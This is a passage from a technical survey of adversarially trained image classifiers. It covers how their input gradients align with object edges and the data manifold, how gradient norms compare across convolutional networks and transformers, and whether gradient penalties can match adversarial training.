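If the background is independent of the class, it contributes the same amount, d, to every gradient on the right. Since the probabilities p(j|x) add up to 1, its total contribution is d − d = 0, and only the parts of the image that carry information about the class remain. Srinivas and colleagues call these parts the signal, and suggest that gradients look right to people when they lie within it. Some datasets have no separate background in this sense. For example, if grass makes a cow more likely, the grass is part of the signal.

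To test the explanation, the researchers trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with varying amounts of adversarial training. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate 128 on-manifold directions at each image. They then added random noise of a fixed size along or perpendicular to these directions and measured how much the output changed. They also measured how closely each network's gradients resembled those of a diffusion model, an image generator that can estimate which small changes would make an image more probable. For this comparison they used a standard measure of visual similarity rather than judging the pictures by eye. They found similar trends in models trained with a gradient penalty or on noisy images.

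As training became more robust, the networks passed through three regimes.

| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Higher than along it, but falling | Roughly constant | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower than along it | Roughly constant | Still high | Most like the diffusion model's |
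| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Drops sharply | Less like the diffusion model's |

The last regime is the most informative because robust training in general can't explain it. The gradients' resemblance to the diffusion model's peaked and then fell, along with accuracy, so more robustness doesn't always improve the gradients. Srinivas and colleagues saw the same decline on ImageNet images shrunk to 64×64 pixels. Etmann and colleagues found that alignment kept growing with robustness on ImageNet, which seems to conflict with this decline. But their measure compares gradients with the image itself, and their networks may not have reached the excessive regime.

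The diffusion model is an imperfect substitute for the best possible classifier. Its gradients describe the whole image, including the background, so if a network's gradients resemble them, that is evidence that the network's gradients lie on the data manifold, but weaker evidence that they lie within the signal. In a separate test that addressed the signal more directly, Srinivas and colleagues placed an irrelevant letter A above or below each MNIST digit and added noise to either the letter or the digit. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and adversarial training made this difference much larger.

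### The stability of gradient explanations

A reliable saliency map should not change much when the image barely changes. Adversarially trained networks have lower curvature, which should make their maps more stable. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that the maps were more stable by one measure but not by another.

Bhusal and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. When they added random noise to an image without changing the prediction, the adversarially trained networks' saliency maps kept more of their structure. These maps were also sparser, with the gradient concentrated in fewer pixels. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal gradients and 1 when a single pixel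 has all the gradient.

Relative output stability worsened. This metric divides the change in the saliency map by the change in the logits and takes the largest ratio among nearby images with the same prediction, so lower values are better.

| Dataset | Gini index, standard | Gini index, adversarial | Relative output stability, standard | Relative output stability, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
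| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 11.03 | 13.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 2.33 | 2.55 |
| ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 2.74 | 2.88 |

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make explanations fluctuate even when the logits barely move. Their score divides the change in the explanation map by the change in the logits, so it can get worse even as the maps become steadier. Suppose a small perturbation changes a standard network's map by 20% and its logits by 2, and changes an adversarially trained network's map by 5% and its logits by 0.4. The second map changes a quarter as much, but the score rises from 0.1 to 0.125. The score also divides each pixel's change by its original gradient, so the many near-zero entries in a sparse map can inflate it. Some of the apparent instability may therefore come from the lower sensitivity and greater sparsity that adversarial training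 produces.

The training budgets were also unusual. On CIFAR-10 the L∞ budget was 0.1, more than three times the standard 8/255. On ImageNette the budget was only 1/255. The ImageNette network's clean accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%, and its robust accuracy reached only 12.2%, so it is weak evidence about strongly robust networks.

Stable maps are not necessarily accurate. As Shah and colleagues point out, an explanation that is the same for every image is perfectly stable but useless. Bhusal and colleagues tested accuracy by removing the pixels with the largest gradients, filling the gaps with noisy estimates from nearby pixels, and measuring how much the same network's performance dropped. Adversarial training made little difference to the score for plain gradients, which went from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and stayed at 0.13 on ImageNette. Adversarial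 training had a much clearer advantage in DiffROAR, but that test trains new networks, so the result may reflect how much information the highlighted pixels contain more than how much the original network depends on them.

People nevertheless preferred the adversarially trained networks' maps. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images on a five-point scale. Average agreement that the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for standard networks and 2.99 for adversarially trained ones, and average trust in the classification was 2.02 for standard networks and 3.08 for adversarially trained ones. Some participants found the sharper maps incomplete, with parts of the object's structure missing.

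Adding a layer that slightly blurs the network's internal features during adversarial training raised the ratings again, to 3.33 and 3.14. It also improved relative output stability on all three datasets, though the change on CIFAR-10 was only from 2.55 to 2.54. The students rated how convincing the maps were, and had no way to check whether the highlighted pixels had determined the prediction.

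## How the differences vary across architectures

On ImageNet, adversarial training shrinks the loss gradient on clean images by a factor of roughly 50 to 100, in both a convolutional network and transformers. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this on 10,000 validation images with six public models, two convolutional ResNet-50s and four Swin transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information from them. The table gives accuracy and the average L1 norm of the loss gradient. The AutoAttack budget was 4/255 in L∞.

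| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Average L1 gradient norm | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.35% | 0% | 3,013 | |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 63.99% | 34.96% | 56.8 | 53× |
| Swin-B, standard | 84.84% | 0% | 3,892 | |
| Swin-B, adversarial | 76.86% | 56.16% | 37.4 | 104× |
| Swin-L, standard | 86.13% | 0% | 2,408 | |
| Swin-L, adversarial | 78.53% | 59.56% | 33.7 | 71× |

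The training method affects the norm far more than the architecture does. The largest norm is only 1.6 times the smallest among the three standard models, and 1.7 times the smallest among the three adversarially trained models.

A larger reduction in gradient norm also doesn't mean a more robust network. Swin-B's norm shrinks more than Swin-L's mainly because the standard Swin-B has a norm 62% higher than the standard Swin-L. After adversarial training the two norms differ by only 11%, and Swin-L has the smaller norm and the higher robust accuracy.

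Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also split the images by whether a ten-step PGD attack left the model with a wrong answer.

| Adversarially trained model | Accuracy under PGD | Average norm, attack failed | Average norm, attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.98% | 11.8 | 86.8 |
| Swin-B | 59.25% | 11.0 | 75.9 |
| Swin-L | 61.33% | 7.1 | 75.6 |

The averages for ResNet-50 and Swin-B are much closer within each group of images than they are overall. If ResNet-50 kept its two group averages but resisted the attack as often as Swin-B, its overall average would be about 42 instead of 57. About three quarters of the gap therefore comes from how often the attack succeeds. This estimate is rough because the groups contain different images for each model.

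In the standard ResNet-50, PGD failed on 0.25% of images, but AutoAttack succeeded on them. The average norm on those images was 0.03, far lower than in any robust model. The network was probably so confident on them that the loss gradient almost vanished, leaving PGD without a useful search direction.

### What differs besides the architecture

The table cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of the training recipe, because different groups trained the robust ResNet-50 and the robust Swins. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that the Swin recipe combined adversarial training with very heavy data augmentation, regularisation, weight averaging and pretraining, and that large convolutional networks trained similarly reached similar robustness.

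Four related models that Reznik and colleagues used in their study of human categorisation support this. Their ResNet-101 had a different optimiser and a shorter training schedule, while the other three trained for 300 epochs with stronger augmentation. The accuracies below come from 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
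| ResNet-101, shorter recipe | Convolutional | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

ConvNeXt-L is almost as robust as Swin-L, which has about as many parameters, and clearly more robust than the smaller transformer. Model size and training recipe could therefore explain much of the gap between the ResNets and the Swins.

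But the recipe alone may not close the gap. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with the Swin recipe cut to half its length, and it reached only 31.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than the public ResNet-50. They also froze its batch-normalisation statistics, which may have lowered its accuracy. ResNet-50 has about a third as many parameters as Swin-B, and it uses ReLU units where Swin uses a smoother activation function.

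These experiments come closest to a controlled comparison of clean gradients, but the researchers report this ResNet-50's gradient norms for only five example images. Those norms were about 5 to 70 times smaller than in a standard ResNet-50. For Swin-B, the reduction ranged from about 140-fold to several hundredfold. Five images are too few to rank the architectures, but they show that an average can hide large differences between images.

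Differences in preprocessing can also be mistaken for effects of architecture. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) proves an upper limit on a network's sensitivity to changes in pixels. This limit is inversely proportional to the smallest standard deviation (σ) used to normalise a colour channel, so architectures that use different values of σ are not directly comparable.

### Why topology matters little before training

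The similar norms of the three standard ImageNet models fit a theoretical result about untrained networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for a wide class of ReLU networks with random starting weights, the L1 norm of the loss gradient grows with the square root of the number of input values, almost regardless of how the neurons are connected.

The square root comes from how a neuron's weights are initialized. For a neuron connected to d pixels, the starting weights are usually random with variance proportional to 1/d, which keeps the size of the neuron's output stable. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√d, so the L1 norm of all d weights is about √d. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example, the damage from an attack grew in proportion to d only because the average weight size stayed the same as d increased.

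In a deep network, the gradient of a score with respect to one pixel is a sum over all the paths from the pixel to the score. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or nothing if a ReLU along the way is off. A neuron with k inputs starts with weights of variance 2/k, and its ReLU is off about half the time, so each step multiplies the path's expected squared contribution by 1/k, apart from a constant factor. Because the weights are uncorrelated, the expected squared gradient is the sum of the paths' expected squared contributions.

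Suppose an image has four pixels and the network has hidden layers of three and five neurons, followed by one score. There are 3 × 5 = 15 paths from each pixel to the score, and each contributes 1/(4 × 3 × 5) = 1/60. Their sum is 15/60 = 1/4, or 1/d, where d is the number of pixels. Doubling the width of a hidden layer doubles the number of paths but halves each contribution, so the sum stays the same.

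For other architectures, we can imagine a random walk backwards from the score that moves from each neuron to one of its inputs. The probability of ending at a given pixel equals that pixel's expected squared gradient, again up to a constant factor. These probabilities add up to 1, so the L2 norm of the gradient depends on neither the connections nor the resolution. The L1 norm is proportional to √d if the walk is equally likely to end at any pixel, which is true of fully connected networks and nearly true of convolutional ones, where only the borders differ.

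None of the architectures in the ImageNet table strictly meets the theorem's conditions. The proof does not cover the residual connections in ResNets and Swins, which add a layer's input to its output, though Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principles to apply to residual networks. The theorem also excludes attention, because its connections depend on the input. Some ordinary convolutional networks are exceptions too, because average pooling makes their gradients smaller.

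### What survives training

The proof no longer applies once training changes the weights, but the square-root growth persisted in the networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Strong enough PGD training eliminated it. As the PGD training got stronger, clean accuracy hardly changed until the growth had almost disappeared, then started to fall.

When images were enlarged, PGD-trained networks had about the same trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability at every size, as if they had first shrunk the images back to their original size. On real photographs from a 12-class version of ImageNet, however, PGD-trained networks had a much better trade-off when trained on the full 256-pixel images than on shrunken copies, so they must have used the extra detail.

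These experiments varied the resolution and kept the network topology nearly the same, so they support the claim about input size after training but do not test whether topology still matters little.

The gap between gradient norms on training and test images also grew with image resolution, specifically with √d, where d is the input dimension. It widened during training because the norms fell on training images and rose on test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to return to their initial gradients away from the training data.

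### Why the reductions are larger on ImageNet

The ImageNet reductions are far larger than the roughly threefold reduction that Finlay and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet figures are for the average loss gradient, while the CIFAR-10 figure is for the largest Jacobian norm over the test set.

The choice of measure doesn't explain the whole difference, because the average L2 norm of the loss gradient shows a similar contrast. It fell 2.5-fold in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, whereas Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that it fell 93-fold, from 28.7 to 0.31, in a Swin transformer on ImageNet. Curvature, measured by the average Hessian norm, fell even more, 12-fold in the ResNet-18 and from about a million to 0.75 in the Swin. But the standard Swin's averages depend heavily on a few extreme images, since the standard deviations across images are several times larger than the averages.

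The perturbation budgets used in training also differed widely. Finlay and colleagues used an L2 budget of 0.01, which changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by only about 0.05 brightness levels if spread evenly. The ImageNet models trained with changes of up to four levels per value, about 87 times as much. The budget for the CIFAR-100 network was equivalent to about half a level per value.

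Resolution probably contributes too. If a standard network's L1 gradient norm grows with √d and a strongly adversarially trained network's hardly grows, the ratio between them grows with √d. Going from 32×32 to 224×224 images would then make the reduction seven times larger, so a tenfold reduction on CIFAR-10 would become a 70-fold reduction on ImageNet. This is a rough estimate, because it applies a pattern from small convolutional networks to much larger architectures.

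### Robust networks can have large layer norms

Networks that are less sensitive around clean images often do not have smaller weights, although one might expect them to. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2020) compared standard and adversarially trained versions of four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10: VGG-11, ResNet-18, SENet-18 and RegNetX-200MF. It used three kinds of adversarial training, including ordinary PGD training and TRADES. The adversarially trained networks had layer norms similar to or larger than those of the standard networks, with the clearest increases in ResNet-18 and SENet-18.

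The norm in this comparison is the most that a layer's output can change when no input value changes by more than 1. For a convolutional layer, Liang and Huang add up the absolute values of all the weights that feed one output channel, and take the largest total over the channels:

‖layer‖∞ = max over output channels i of Σ |Kᵢ,ⱼ,ₖ,ₜ|

Here K is the list of weights, j numbers the input channels, and k and t give the position within the filter. As with singular values, multiplying the layer norms gives only a loose upper limit on the network's sensitivity, because the layers can cancel each other out. For example, suppose the first layer computes ReLU(100x) twice, and the second multiplies both results by 100 and subtracts one from the other. The layer norms are 100 and 200, so the upper limit is 20,000, but the output is always zero.

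A network can also be very steep in places that do not affect its robustness. Liang and Huang proved that if images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, a network can classify every image correctly under any attack of size ε and still have an arbitrarily large maximum slope. The steep parts can lie in the gaps between classes, where no attack of that size can move an image.

Batch normalisation makes layer norms even less informative. Multiplying all the weights in a convolutional layer by ten also multiplies the layer's norm by ten, but a batch-normalisation layer directly after it cancels this factor once its running averages have adjusted.

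Liang and Huang also tested whether making the layer norms smaller would help without adversarial training. They attacked the resulting networks with AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of only 1/255, because none had meaningful robust accuracy at 4/255 or 8/255. The table compares training with no penalty on the L∞ layer norms to training with their strongest penalty.

| Architecture | Clean, no penalty | Robust, no penalty | Clean, strongest penalty | Robust, strongest penalty |
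|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 90.4% | 60.2% | 91.8% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.2% | 37.0% | 93.0% | 20.0% |
| SENet-18 | 93.1% | 35.7% | 93.0% | 28.6% |
| RegNetX-200MF | 91.8% | 34.8% | 93.4% | 23.2% |

The strongest penalty reduced robust accuracy in all four architectures, as did the strongest settings of the three other methods tested for shrinking the layers. Milder settings sometimes helped slightly. Roth and colleagues had also found that penalizing every layer's largest singular value left the Jacobian at clean images almost unchanged.

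Architecture can also affect robustness without adversarial training. Among the unpenalised networks, VGG-11, the only one of the four without residual connections, was far more robust than the others at a perturbation budget of 1/255, but this advantage disappeared at the usual budgets.

### Robust networks are sensitive to similar changes

Adversarial training also makes networks with different architectures more alike in which pixels they respond to. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared standard and robust versions of two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. The comparison used 100 clean images from an ImageNet-style dataset, and every network classified all of them correctly.

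For each image, a network's sensitivity map recorded the sign of each entry in the loss gradient as +1 or −1, with entries whose absolute value was at most 0.00001 set to 0. The comparison used the cosine similarity between two networks' maps. For example, the maps (+1, 0, −1, 0) and (+1, 0, −1, +1) have a similarity of 0.82. If all the signs in the second map were reversed, the similarity would be −0.82, even though the same pixels would be marked. A high similarity therefore requires two networks to agree on which pixels matter and on the direction in which changing them raises the loss.

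The average similarity was close to zero between two standard networks and between a standard network and a robust one. It was positive for every pair of robust networks, including those that paired a convolutional network with a transformer. The robust models came from three research groups, so a shared training recipe cannot explain the result.

The fixed threshold complicates the comparison between standard and robust networks. In the ImageNet models that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured, the average gradient entry was more than a thousand times this threshold in the standard networks but only about 20 to 40 times in the robust ones. The maps of standard networks may therefore mark almost every pixel. If so, a similarity near zero mainly means that their signs disagree. But the threshold alone cannot produce the positive similarity between robust networks, because random signs would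 average to zero even if the networks marked the same pixels.

Wang and colleagues tested whether this similarity affects attacks by computing perturbations on one robust network and applying them to the others. They used ten-step PGD with an L∞ budget of 4/255 on 500 images. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Network used to compute the attack | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
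|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% |

An attack computed on another robust network succeeded between a tenth and a third as often as one computed on the target itself. Sharing an architecture was not enough for attacks to transfer. Perturbations computed on the standard ResNet-50 fooled that network every time but fooled the robust ResNet-50 on only 0.4% of images. Architecture or training recipe may still affect transfer, since the highest transfer rate was from Swin-B to ViT-B, two transformers that the same group trained.

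Wang and colleagues also found this pattern in a system that answers questions about pictures. They varied the system's image encoder and kept its language model the same. Three robust encoders had sensitivity maps that were similar to one another but had almost no similarity to the standard encoder's map. All four encoders had the same architecture, so the experiment extends the finding to another task but not to other architectures.

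Robust networks also seem to be more alike in which input changes they are insensitive to. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) compares ResNets and VGGs on CIFAR-10 by testing whether changes that barely affect one network's last hidden layer also barely affect another's. After standard training, this similarity was high among the ResNets, and after adversarial training it was also high between ResNets and VGGs.

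Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, transferred robustness between networks, including networks with different architectures. They trained new networks on clean images to match the input gradients of a robust network. The new networks became nearly as robust as a strong baseline trained adversarially from scratch.

### Convolutional networks and transformers under one recipe

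The best-controlled test would train convolutional networks and transformers with the same recipe, with and without adversarial training, and compare their gradients on clean images. No one seems to have published this comparison. Recent studies that control the recipe more closely mostly compare accuracy, and their results depend on the amount of data.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained networks fine-tuned for robustness on six datasets with limited training data. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best, but the networks also differed in their pretraining, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of architecture. In *SORA* (2026), which tests a faster form of adversarial training on small datasets, a small vision transformer also generally did worse than ResNet-type networks.

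On the full ImageNet dataset, *EasyRobust* (2025) finds the opposite, that adversarially trained transformers outperform convolutional networks. The training recipe can also matter a lot, since the paper's small transformer was 3.7 points more accurate under AutoAttack than an earlier robust model of the same size.

Two studies from 2026 come closer to measuring gradients. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* covers standard and adversarially trained networks of both types, but it measures the perturbations that attacks produce, which can differ from the gradient at the clean image.

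Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, measured how much the average norm of input gradients varied between batches of CIFAR-10 images. The standard deviation across batches was 34.5% of the mean for ViT-B/16, 26.8% for DenseNet-121 and 24.7% for ResNet-18. They conclude that the transformer has noisier gradients, which make adversarial training less effective. But batches would also vary more if the transformer had a wider range of gradient norms across images, for example because it misclassified more of them. Without the average norms, or the same measurements for standard networks, these figures cannot show whether adversarial training reduces sensitivity more in one architecture than in another.

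## Do the same gradients appear, and protect, without adversarial training?

Adversarially trained models have small gradients that follow the edges of objects, but these gradients could be just a by-product of the training. One test is to make models robust by other means and look at their gradients. Any trait that all the robust models share is probably tied to robustness itself rather than to adversarial training in particular. A stronger test is to train a model to have such gradients, without using adversarial examples, and then attack it. If the model resists, the gradients are more than a by-product, although a training loss usually changes more than the thing it targets.

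### Penalising the size of the gradient

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran the stronger test on ImageNet with the Swin-B transformer. Their loss adds a gradient-norm penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss L, and uses only clean images:

L_total = 0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

Here ε is 4/255, and dividing it by σ = 0.225 converts it to the network's normalised pixel units. The penalty is the first-order one that approximates adversarial training, but weighted 1.5 times as heavily relative to the clean loss. For each batch, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then differentiates that gradient's norm with respect to the weights. This takes five passes through the network, compared with eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps, and 63% of that method's running time.

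The table compares the result with an adversarially trained Swin-B. Both models started from a pretrained standard network.

| Swin-B training | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At 4/255, the model trained with the penalty reaches 92% of the adversarially trained model's robust accuracy. The two models are nearly equal at smaller budgets, though an adversarially trained model might do better there if trained with a smaller budget. Under 100-step PGD, the gap widens as the budget grows but stays below ten points up to 32/255. A heavier penalty, with weights of 0.6 and 1.4, raised AutoAttack accuracy to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

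A gradient penalty could cause gradient masking, because it shrinks the signal that most attacks follow. A network could also reduce the penalty just by becoming more confident. Among other checks for masking, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues doubled the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, which raised their success rate by only 0.02 points. They also tested the penalised model on perturbations computed from the adversarially trained model. It classified 63.59% of those images correctly, compared with 54% when the perturbations were computed from its own gradients. If its gradients were useless to an attacker, the transferred perturbations should have caused more errors than the direct ones.

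On clean images, the two robust models have nearly identical gradients.

| Average on clean ImageNet images | Standard | Gradient-norm penalty | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of loss gradient | 28.7 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Hessian norm | about 1,000,000 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Relative curvature | about 10,000 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Correlation of edges with class-score gradient | −0.45 | +0.56 | +0.56 |

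The penalty has no term for edges or curvature, yet it changed both as much as adversarial training did. Gradients that follow edges are therefore not specific to adversarial training. The result also fits the explanation by Srinivas and colleagues, in which training that shrinks a network's gradients first reduces its sensitivity to unnatural changes.

The penalty also avoided a common failure of one-step adversarial training. Training on FGSM images is equivalent, to first order, to penalising the gradient norm. But when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B on FGSM images with random starting points, its robustness collapsed partway through training. At epoch 57 it classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but only 9.78% under 100-step PGD. This is probably because FGSM training uses the loss at only one point some distance from each image, so a network can learn to keep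 the loss low there while it rises elsewhere. The penalty depends on the gradient at the image itself, so a network can't reduce it this way.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, a small residual network trained with the penalty reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.05% for the same network trained adversarially. The penalised network was much more accurate on clean images, at 77.74% against 69.81%. That difference may be partly due to a weak baseline, since the network that Tsipras and colleagues trained adversarially with the same budget reached 79.57% on clean images.

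### Why the activation function matters

Researchers had tried gradient penalties for years without matching adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that the ReLU was the cause. They took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GELU or SiLU units, which have a similar shape but no corner. The swap reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they fine-tuned the networks for three epochs, and did the same to an unmodified ReLU network for a fair comparison. They then trained copies of each network for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or three-step PGD.

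| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-norm penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial | GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Smooth activations improved adversarial training by one or two points and the gradient penalty by more than 23. The penalty then comes within three points of adversarial training in a convolutional network, so the penalty's success on Swin-B doesn't depend on the transformer design.

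In a ReLU network, gradient descent on the penalty can shrink the weights, but it can't account for units switching on or off. Suppose a unit's output is ReLU(3x + b), with x = 0.1 and b = −0.2. The unit is on, and its slope with respect to x is 3. Lowering b to −0.4 would switch the unit off and reduce the slope to zero, which would lower the penalty. But a tiny change in b leaves the slope at 3, so gradient descent on the penalty doesn't move b. With SiLU, the slope falls smoothly from 1.65 to 1.35 over the same change in b, so gradient descent can reduce the penalty by lowering b.

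The ReLU network's clean accuracy of 16.94% shows that training failed. This is evidence that a strong gradient penalty is hard to optimise in a ReLU network, but it gives little evidence about whether small gradients would protect one. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training could collapse even with smooth activations unless they used an adaptive optimiser, which scales the step for each weight separately, and started with a very low learning rate.

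Smoothness may not be the only property of an activation function that matters. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reports a method for making a vision transformer's attention-based explanations more stable under attack, but it worked only with GELU. The paper leaves open why softplus, which is also smooth, behaved differently. This result is about explanations, but the stability of predictions could depend on other things.

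### Penalising the largest singular value

Roth and colleagues argued in 2020 that penalties on the input gradient are too weak to stop iterative attacks. In their view, such a penalty, like one-step adversarial training, amounts to a single round of the power method, so it may reduce sensitivity in one direction but not in a more dangerous one.

They expected a penalty on the Jacobian's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, to be a poor substitute too. In the toy model the singular values are 4 and 3, so the Frobenius norm is 5. Reducing the 3 to zero would lower the Frobenius norm to 4 without changing the largest stretch. An earlier paper, *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018), used this norm as a defence, in an extra training phase after normal training.

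Roth and colleagues instead penalised the largest singular value, ‖J‖, at each training image:

L_total = L + (λ/2) · ‖J‖²

Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network and a much larger WideResNet on CIFAR-10, setting λ so that the penalty and adversarial training gave similar clean accuracy. The smaller network reached 84.6% with the penalty and 83.6% with adversarial training, and the larger one 91.3% and 91.8%. Under ten-step PGD, the penalised and adversarially trained networks were about equally robust over a range of perturbation sizes. Some networks were trained on a mixture of the two objectives, and shifting the balance between them caused no clear change in robustness. Penalising each layer's weights separately, which had barely changed the Jacobian at clean images, brought little robustness.

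The match is good evidence for their theorem linking adversarial training to the operator norm, but weaker evidence that clean images are enough. Roth and colleagues describe a second version of the penalty, which they found slightly more stable:

(λ/2) · ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖²

where v is the most stretched direction and f gives the scores. Their settings include a perturbation size of 1.75, the same as in adversarial training, which suggests that they used this version. If so, the network did see perturbed images during training, and the method is close to TRADES, which also penalises the difference between clean and perturbed outputs. It also costs as much as adversarial training.

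A separate comparison only partly supports the preference for penalising the largest singular value. Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*, trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST and on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. They compared a penalty on the largest singular value with a Frobenius penalty, a layer-by-layer penalty and ordinary weight decay. Penalising the largest singular value protected best against PGD on KMNIST, but every method except weight decay came first for some combination of dataset and attack. They also found that one round of the power method estimated the largest singular value accurately enough for training. They did not test adversarial training, so their results can't show whether any of these penalties matches it.

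### How far the two findings agree

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, partly because Roth and colleagues never trained a network with a gradient penalty. They argued against the penalty from the geometry of attacks. Their networks also used ReLU, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later found that training ReLU networks with a strong gradient penalty fails. Someone who had tried the penalty on those networks might well have concluded that it was too weak, but because of ReLU rather than the geometry of attacks.

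The geometric argument also applies less well to cross-entropy, which most attacks and most adversarial training use, because the direction that changes the scores most may not be the one that raises the loss. Against the penalised Swin-B, iterative attacks can improve less on a single-step attack because the model's curvature at clean images is very low.

But Roth and colleagues were right that a gradient penalty protects less well than training against an iterative attack. The gap is 4.5 points at 4/255 and grows with the allowed perturbation, as expected if the first-order approximation becomes less accurate further from the image. Neither group trained both penalties on the same network. Doing so with smooth activations and testing with AutoAttack would show whether the remaining gap comes from directions the loss gradient misses or from curvature.

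### Imposing edges without limiting size

The gradient-norm penalty had the side effect of making gradients follow edges. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained Swin-B directly to have gradients that follow edges, without limiting their size. For each clean image, they picked a class at random, favouring those to which the network gave higher probability, and added a loss that is lowest when the gradient of that class's score points in the same direction as the image's edge map. The loss depends only on the angle between the two, so the gradient's size doesn't affect it.

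The resulting model had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Its robust accuracy was about 62% of what adversarial training achieves, with a similar loss of clean accuracy. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness.

Their failed attempts complicate that conclusion. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 with GELU units. Similarity is the cosine similarity between the edge map and whichever kind of gradient the training was meant to align with it.

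| ResNet-50 training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ten-step PGD | Similarity to edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.05% | 1.04% | |
| Align class-score gradient | 57.51% | 25.46% | 0.74 |
| Align saliency map (absolute values) | 74.43% | 2.80% | 0.96 |
| Align loss gradient | 74.21% | 1.21% | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | 59.38% | 38.22% | |

The network with the most edge-like saliency map has almost no defence against adversarial attacks. Its gradients have the right size at each pixel, but their signs flip rapidly between neighbouring pixels, which the saliency map hides because it shows absolute values. So a saliency map can trace an object's outline almost perfectly without any gain in robustness. In the last failed attempt, training did not align the loss gradient with the edges at all, so the result doesn't test whether edge-aligned gradients protect a network.

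The successful version may also work for a reason other than perceptual similarity. An edge map has no negative values and is the same whichever class the algorithm picks, so the loss pushes the gradients of different class scores towards one shared direction. The predicted class depends on the differences between scores, and gradients that point the same way partly cancel when one score is subtracted from another. In the toy model, the two score gradients are perpendicular and have lengths 3 and 4, so the gradient of the difference has length 5. If they pointed in the same direction, its length would be 1. Measuring this gradient in the edge-trained model would show how much of the model's robustness comes from the cancellation.

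### Training for gradients that resemble a class

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, avoided a single shared direction by giving each class its own target. Their loss is

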